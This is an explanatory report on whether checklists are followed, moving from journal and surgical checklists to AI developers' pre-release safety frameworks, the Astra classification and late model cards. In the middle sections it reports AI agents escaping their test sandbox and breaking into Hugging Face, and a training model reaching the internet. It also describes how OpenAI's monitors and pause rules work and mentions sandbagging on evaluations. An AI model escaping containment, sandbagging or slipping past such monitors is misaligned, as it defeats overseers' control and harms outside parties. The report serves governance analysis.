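The timing may explain part of the result. Authors can easily add the temperature of an animal house just before they submit a paper, but they have to calculate a sample size before the experiment starts. Hair and colleagues acknowledge that asking at submission may be too late. Some items were also unclear, and authors are unlikely to interpret those more consistently than the trained assessors did. The assessors agreed closely on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed slightly less often than chance would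 predict on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis.

Reporting seems to improve more when somebody checks the answers. Hair and colleagues cite two studies that found better reporting at the *Nature* journals after editors made a different checklist compulsory and were substantially involved in enforcing it. Those studies compared papers from before and after the change, so something else may have caused the improvement. But an earlier randomised trial found that papers improved when a medical journal assessed them against reporting guidelines during peer review.

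### Designing the list with its users

Designers can try to avoid badly fitting items by consulting the people who will use the checklist. Michael Madaio and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this in 2020 for an AI fairness checklist, because they thought AI ethics principles were too abstract to apply. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they interviewed practitioners and revised the list with them over several rounds. They asked how teams found and dealt with fairness problems, what practitioners wanted or feared from a checklist, and how their organisations might use one.

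Madaio and colleagues concluded that a checklist could give formal backing to work that individual advocates had been doing ad hoc. They also recognised that no procedure can settle a conflict between values by itself. The practitioners were discussing a checklist still being designed, so their answers can't show whether involving users leads to fuller use later. The study also predates AI companies' release policies.

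### What the evidence separates

In the *PLOS ONE* study, authors filled in the form at their desks and most completed it, yet their papers hardly changed. Interruption can't explain that result. Lack of time better explains poor checklist use in live work such as flying or surgery, though even there the cockpit counts give only modest support. The evidence that bad procedure design is a cause is more direct, because many crews departed from the same checklist in the same way.

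The trial does not separate decoupling from the effects of auditing. Meyer and Rowan would expect authors to complete a form to satisfy a journal and leave the paper unchanged. Power would expect the same, since the journal checked only whether the form had arrived. Adding a third group, in which editors compared a random half of the items with the manuscript, would help distinguish the two explanations. Improvement in only those items would favour Power's. The World Bank project leaders' description of economic analysis as paperwork fits both equally well.

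Gradual drift and poor design are also hard to tell apart, because either could lead everybody to take the same shortcut. Old records should show which one happened. If crews followed a procedure at first and slowly abandoned it, they probably drifted, and closer monitoring might get them to follow it again. If they never followed it, the airline should rewrite it. Berman's observations, like most observational studies, show what crews were doing during one period but not how they came to do it.

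### Whether surgical checklists save lives

Whether checklists are fully used matters little unless full use improves outcomes. The best evidence comes from surgery, where two large studies reached very different results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after the WHO checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across the province. Ontario's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one within about two years.

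| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. That range excludes the halving found in the first study, but not a smaller, worthwhile benefit. If the checklist caused the whole fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

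The two sets of patients also differed. About 61% of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures and a fifth were on the eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the first study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in high-income countries, one of them in Toronto, but that drop was not statistically significant either. Complications at those four hospitals did fall significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and there was no similar drop in Ontario. Part of that difference may be due to measurement, since the first study's eight hospitals used trained data collectors to find complications while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records.

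Haynes and colleagues also measured whether care changed, by tracking six safety steps, including a sponge count and antibiotics at the right time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, and appropriate use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%. These changes are plausible reasons for better results.

One hospital does not fit that explanation. It performed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have helped in ways other than the six steps, such as by getting the team to discuss the operation beforehand. Or something else may have improved at the same time, which can't be ruled out without a comparison group. Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the room did not account for the results, but staff may still have taken more care because they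 knew about the project.

### A weak tool or weak use

Many critics of the Ontario study blamed the hospitals. The hospitals' self-reported compliance never fell below 98% after June 2010, but each theatre's checklist coordinator judged whether the team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The video and observation studies in Copenhagen and Adelaide support his doubts. The ministry also did not require team training, which several of the successful projects elsewhere had included.

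Robblee, Weiser and colleagues (2014) debated the findings in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, an exchange of letters in the same journal. One letter describes the checklist as a tool for reducing communication errors. If that is its purpose, a tick in the record is weak evidence that the team used it.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that few of their critics had considered whether the checklist worked less well than people had hoped. They thought it was never plausible that the checklist would halve deaths, because that exceeded the combined effect of its components and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many of the items, such as monitoring blood oxygen, had been routine in North American hospitals for decades. They also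 pointed out that they had used the same method as the studies that found large benefits.

Their own data offer some support for this. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener, did no better than late adopters. However, the finding that no single hospital had a significant fall in deaths shows very little, because the median hospital performed 633 operations in the later period, which at the provincial average would mean about four deaths.

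Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with those whose teams did not is an obvious way to test whether fuller use improves results, though it may not settle the question. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. The odds of death for those patients were 77% lower than before the checklist was introduced. The odds were no lower when staff completed only part of it, and 57% higher when they completed none of it.

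Leaving a form blank is unlikely to have caused that increase. Staff are more likely to skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger. Suppose the checklist has no effect, and a hospital treats 9,000 planned patients with a 0.5% risk of death and 1,000 emergency patients with a 5% risk. If staff complete the checklist for 95% of the planned patients and 40% of the emergencies, the death rate will be 0.7% among patients with a completed checklist and 3.1% among the rest, so the checklist will appear to prevent more than three quarters of deaths.

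Randomisation avoids this problem. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015) reports a stepped wedge trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues, covering five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals. In a stepped wedge trial, every group eventually receives the treatment, but in random order. Because some specialties were still working without the checklist after others had started, the researchers could separate its effect from general improvement over time better than a simple before-and-after study can.

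*Causal analysis of World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist implementation quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial's reductions in complications and length of stay as robust. It doesn't list a reduction in deaths, so the trial doesn't support the claim that checklists halve surgical deaths. The evidence is also limited because the trial randomised only five specialties and staff knew when they had started using the checklist. Still, the trial suggests that the checklist can improve care in a wealthy country, which strengthens the case that Ontario's hospitals used it poorly.

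Ontario remains a better guide than the trials to what happens when a government orders every hospital to adopt a checklist and report its own compliance. Hospitals in trials have researchers on site and staff who want the project to succeed, while most Ontario hospitals had a reporting deadline. Someone would have had to watch a sample of operations at the time to find out whether the Ontario teams used the checklist badly or used it well with little effect.

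## What AI developers' pre-release checks require

AI developers write their own pre-release checks and judge whether their models pass. Assessing whether a company followed its checks starts with their wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company publicly applied it to a hard case, the Astra model, in the summer of 2026. A rewrite was planned, but OpenAI was still using the April 2025 thresholds when it classified Astra in September.

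### How a model passes through OpenAI's framework

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment. It tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

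Each capability has two thresholds. (A zero-day exploit, mentioned below, uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
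| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

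OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do in the world rather than a score on a test. Its staff choose evaluations that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and people then have to decide whether it has. A model might perform worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes this problem, or else to assume the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate.

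OpenAI's requirements for a model rated High depend on the capability. For all three capabilities, OpenAI must protect the model with stronger security. For biological and cyber capabilities, it must also have safeguards against misuse before external deployment. If the model is rated High for cyberattacks, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company.

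At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. But in April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written the standard those safeguards would have to meet. Until it does, the framework requires it to "halt further development" for all three capabilities.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The executives who run OpenAI's business can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

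### Astra and the instruction to halt

Evaluations of Astra raised concern within a few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the previous night, from those results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment.

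Some work on Astra continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that some of the model's training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. If the instruction applies only after a formal designation, the company was free to continue in August. If a possible crossing is enough, the answer depends on whether the August requirements counted as the missing standard. The post of 18 August calls them the "strictest level of security safeguards" but does not identify them as a Critical standard. Read literally, the instruction also lets the halt end once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not yet met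 them, although another passage requires the safeguards to be in place during development.

OpenAI paused work and tightened security before it was sure, so nothing here suggests that it ignored the result. But the case shows that even a prominent item is hard to mark as done or not done when the company fills in the details of the standard after the model exists.

### Where the other developers differ

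*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, compares the wording of twelve companies' policies as they stood in 2025. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and the others may have changed theirs, so some of the differences below may no longer hold in December 2026.

Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Meta described threats most concretely. One of its scenarios is a fully automated attack that takes over a large company's network even though the company has installed every update and uses multi-factor login. Only Anthropic documented in detail the role of a senior executive responsible for risk. xAI removed its draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version of August 2025,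 though its policy does have a threshold for honesty.

The table compares these policies with OpenAI's item by item. The last column considers what someone outside the company could establish from public information.

| Item | OpenAI | How another developer differs | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned deployment, with further testing during development | Meta also commits to monitoring after release, in more detail than Google DeepMind | Only for public releases |
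| Test | Evaluations of three capabilities | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Only if the developer publishes its tests and results |
| Threshold | High and Critical, described in words | xAI dropped its draft capability thresholds | Sometimes, by testing the released model |
| Required response | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Google DeepMind requires an adequate safety case before external deployment | Partly, for safeguards that users encounter |
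| Decision-maker | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic describes a senior risk officer | The role is public, but the deliberation is not |
| Publication duty | Show externally that the safeguards are sufficient | xAI commits to sharing evaluation results | Whether a report exists, but not whether it is complete |
| Exceptions | Leadership can reject the advice | Google DeepMind uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Only if the developer discloses them |

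Outsiders can most easily check whether a report exists. More important items, such as whether the response was strong enough, are harder to check because they depend on private information and undefined words. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as it promises, just as it does to interpret "meaningful" in its biological threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance the company needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

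### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI's researchers quantified such complaints by scoring companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores. The reviewers started from the existing marks, so their review was not an independent re-scoring, but the team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others can check them.

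The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The lowest score was 8%.

These scores are low, but the researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, and AI risk management is much younger than the fields the benchmark draws on. So they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and its rival scores 10% and 60%. They average 50% and 35%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 70%. Across all 65 criteria, the combined score is 54%, three times the median.

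That figure is good evidence that companies could write stronger policies, because at least one competitor has already adopted each practice. It is weaker evidence that a company could follow all those practices at once. The study also measures only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could get credit for a clear threshold that is far too high.

SaferAI's comparison, which judged only companies' policies, placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considered evidence such as safety research and model reports, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's method would rate a company with a detailed policy that nobody follows well above one with careful staff and a vague policy.

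SaferAI's main conclusion is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to judge afterwards whether it kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most also kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry because each release would make the next look less dangerous.

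### Does fast-changing science justify the discretion?

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some discretion. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that there is no established way to determine how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, or which safeguards a given capability calls for. A precise rule based on last year's tests could block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Discretion also allows a company to do more than its policy requires. In August 2026, OpenAI added a monitoring requirement for all use of Astra with tools once it suspected the model might be Critical, without waiting for a final classification.

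SaferAI's researchers accept that the discretion may be pragmatic. Their results also suggest where that defence is weakest.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Companies fall furthest short of their peers in governance, which covers matters such as who decides, who audits the decision and what the board sees. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. A company can name the person who can stop a release without knowing how capable its next model will be. These results suggest that scientific uncertainty isn't the main reason for vague policies, since it would cause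 the largest shortfalls in the scientific areas.

The defence is much stronger for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reach only 39%. Here a company could keep its discretion and still help outsiders by explaining each judgement it makes. For example, it could publish which evidence led it to treat a result as High instead of Critical, and what would have changed its mind.

### What counts as deployment

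The scope of a rule that applies "before deployment" depends on what counts as deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Under this definition, a company deploys a model both when it lets the public use the model through a website and when its own engineers start using the model to write code.

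OpenAI treats external and internal deployment as separate events in its sequence of safety reviews. Research comes before both. During research, staff train and test a model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to restrict what the model can reach.

Using a model internally can be risky even without customers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's account, employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. A model that leaked data or evaded controls there could do serious damage before any release committee met.

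OpenAI's rules cover internal use unevenly. At the High level, the framework's main table requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with cyber capability. For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research would do much of its work inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, applies to externally deployed models, and covers internally deployed ones only "in some cases", with respect to risks from a model getting around oversight.

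Training and testing happen before public release, so a company can comply fully with a rule about release while a model under test causes harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs, in pursuit of a goal.) The agents ran on an unreleased model other than Astra. A release gate could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing, when a developer is still collecting the evidence for a release decision. Evaluating a model's ability to attack computers means letting it try, so the check itself can be dangerous.

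OpenAI had been monitoring its models before the incident, but mainly in internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not applied this monitoring to every training run or other use of a model with tools. Afterwards the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for models at or above the capability of one called Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

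In the new system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which helps explain why a company might prefer to monitor selectively.

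OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have given people plenty of time to intervene. However, a replay is an easy test because the designers already knew what had gone wrong.

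In September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and reached the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This real incident is better evidence than the replay, but it also shows that the strengthened containment had failed again. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

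The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge "during AI development itself".

### Safety cases before training continues

In response, OpenAI proposed requiring approval much earlier in a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

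The documentation would explain how the team discourages misaligned behaviour in training, contains the model and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the practical steps. For instance, staff and AI agents would search the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and the company would store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.

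卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the approval procedure. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for holes in its argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Under the older Preparedness Framework, by contrast, leadership can reject the safety advisers' recommendation.

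Even after approval, training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, and the company would need a plan for pausing all affected runs if a newly discovered problem undermined the safety case. The dissenting report addresses a weakness of World Bank appraisals, in which the analyst usually worked for someone who wanted the project approved. However, the dissenter and the reviewers with a veto would still be OpenAI employees.

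The guidelines call for publishing the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents, so outsiders would learn more about failures than before. Safety cases, however, would go to internal oversight bodies and auditors, so the public might not be able to see how thoroughly the company had checked the runs that went well.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and they covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November the requirement was broader, and any research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

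OpenAI has also suggested that the whole industry tie its checks to capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such a rule could apply before a model's release, but it needs a measure of capability that everybody accepts. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would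 enforce the limits.

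## Whether AI developers finish and publish the checks before release

An AI developer that releases a model without a safety report may have skipped the tests, rushed them, or finished them properly and not published the results. Critics often conclude that the developer skipped them, but outsiders find these cases hard to tell apart because they usually see only the report, which developers call a system card or model card.

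### How to tell a missing test from a missing report

| What happened | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not run the test | Logs with no run before release, or an admission by the company | A report that omits the test |
| The company ran the test in less time than planned | The original plan, compared with the actual dates and number of attempts | A short test, which the company may have planned that way |
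| The company ran the test but reported it late or not at all | Logs dated before release, compared with the report's publication date | A late report alone |

Normally only the publication date of the test results is public. A company could clear up most disputes about whether it finished the checks before release by publishing when each test started and finished and which version of the model was tested. The version matters because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. If staff tested only an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the released model may still be untested.

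A shortened test can give the same result as a full one but provide weaker evidence. Suppose a company plans 200 attempts at a dangerous task but has time for only 50, and the model fails all of them. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper limit on the model's true success rate after n straight failures is about 3 ÷ n, which is 6% after 50 attempts and 1.5% after 200. The company could truthfully report "no successes" in either case, so readers also need to know the number of attempts.

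### Release dates and report dates

The simplest measure of lateness is:

reporting lag = date of safety report − date of release

| Model | Released | Safety report | Lag in days | Does the report cover the released version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | At most 23 | Yes, as a "preview", with few safety results |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | At most 4 | Yes, in little detail |
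| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | No report |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Mostly, but some outside tests used earlier checkpoints |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | At most 42 | It covers the versions on offer in August |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Yes |
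| Google, Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | – | Disputed |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | By 3 June 2026 | At most 56 | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | By 24 April 2026 | A few at most | Yes, and mostly by proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 | Yes, together with Mythos 5 |
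| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Yes, with later corrections |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to limited users | By 13 October 2026 | At most 13 | Unclear |

"By" means that the report first appeared no later than the date given. Some of these limits are loose. The limit for Muse Spark is the date of *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compares safety reports, including Meta's, so Meta may have published its report much earlier. The limit for Llama 4 is 9 April 2025, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) mentioned criticism of Meta's card.

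Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date of each card's latest update, so it does not always show whether the first version was late. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, which would suggest a lag of 94 days, but a card had existed since April. The Gemini 3 Pro card was last updated on the day of the model's release, so it must have been out by then. Google announced Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, and the card was last updated on 13 October, so the first version may or may not have been late.

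The table includes two releases because they were disputed, so it can't show how often the industry reports late. It does show that Google published its model card about three weeks late in spring 2025 but on time for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Google DeepMind also published a separate report on severe risks that month, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

A safety report published on time can still need correcting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a log of changes made after release. On 9 September, OpenAI added limitations to its account of the alignment tests and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original tests. Readers can use the log to see what OpenAI knew on release day, which they could not learn from a page showing only the latest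 update.

Companies also release new versions under an existing name, and a card may not cover them. OpenAI published one card for the preview of GPT-5.6 and another for the later release. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for later models, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra attached to the Astra card. Separate cards and addenda make it easier to tell which tests belong to which model.

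### Google's "experimental" release

According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from 25 March 2025. At the White House in 2023, Google had promised to publish reports, including tests for dangerous capabilities, on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art.

Google gave two explanations for the missing card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release experimental. The six-page card appeared in mid-April. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

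Calling the model experimental is a weak defence, because Google's promise covered public releases and the public was using the model. A stronger defence is that the promise, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, contains no deadline. But a report published after people have started using a model can't help them decide whether to start.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, saw two possible reasons for the delay. The card had no results from attempts to extract dangerous material such as instructions for bioweapons, which suggested to him that Google had not finished testing. Or Google may have finished but withheld the results until the model was available to all its users. Google's statement of 2 April supports the second explanation but doesn't list the tests or their dates.

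Google later expanded its model card. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the card had 17 pages that July, including eight on severe risks and half a page on external evaluations. The added material may be older results that Google had not yet written up, or new ones.

### GPT-4.1 and the exemption for lesser models

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan point out that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risk, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the new model had crossed a threshold.

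OpenAI's argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, it published a system card reporting that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High level in any category. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than those models at the relevant tasks, it was probably below High too.

The argument doesn't work for safeguards, since a less capable model can be easier to misuse. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some safety scores. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 0.97 for o3. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people.

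By then, outsiders had begun testing GPT-4.1 themselves. SplxAI found the model three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI sells tests that look for weaknesses in AI systems, so it has an interest in finding problems, but OpenAI had not published its own safety report for the model.

OpenAI probably did not break the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. The weakness in the rule is that the developer decides which of its models are important enough to need a report.

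### Grok 4's card in August

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the words "last updated" and the date 20 August. An earlier version may have existed, so 42 days is an upper limit on the lag. The card gives no reason for a delay.

On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's interface for developers and 71% in its consumer version. Human experts scored 22%. xAI described expert-level biology as its area of highest concern, but noted that these tests measure knowledge and that a high score does not necessarily mean a higher risk. The company had installed filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons.

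The card doesn't give the date xAI switched on the filters. If they were running on 9 July, xAI's main failure was slow reporting. If xAI added them in August, people could have used a model with strong biology skills for weeks without a safeguard that the company thought necessary. The card describes the versions "now available to our customers", so its results don't establish what xAI had tested by July.

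xAI has continued to publish cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, assesses misuse and loss of control, and applies the company's framework to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

### Which model was Deep Think?

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning about a problem. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement called it a "major upgrade". The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

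The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that their results supported the launch.

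On 19 February, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card for it. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that subscribers used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Swagath's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026) supports this inference by describing the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives some support to Google's first answer, because it treats Deep Think as a mode of Gemini 3 Pro.

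The jump in scores is a reason to retest the underlying model, whichever it was. Some of the jump would be expected because Deep Think uses more computation than the ordinary mode, but extra computation can also make a model better at dangerous tasks. Google DeepMind had published a separate card, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for an earlier version.

If the second reply is accurate, Google tested the upgrade but failed to publish the results. The first reply makes that harder to believe, because a company with new evaluations would normally mention them before relying on old ones. But the spokesperson may not have known about the new ones.

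OpenAI handled a similar case more openly. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could change the risk. The card shows where OpenAI relied on that judgement, so readers can question it.

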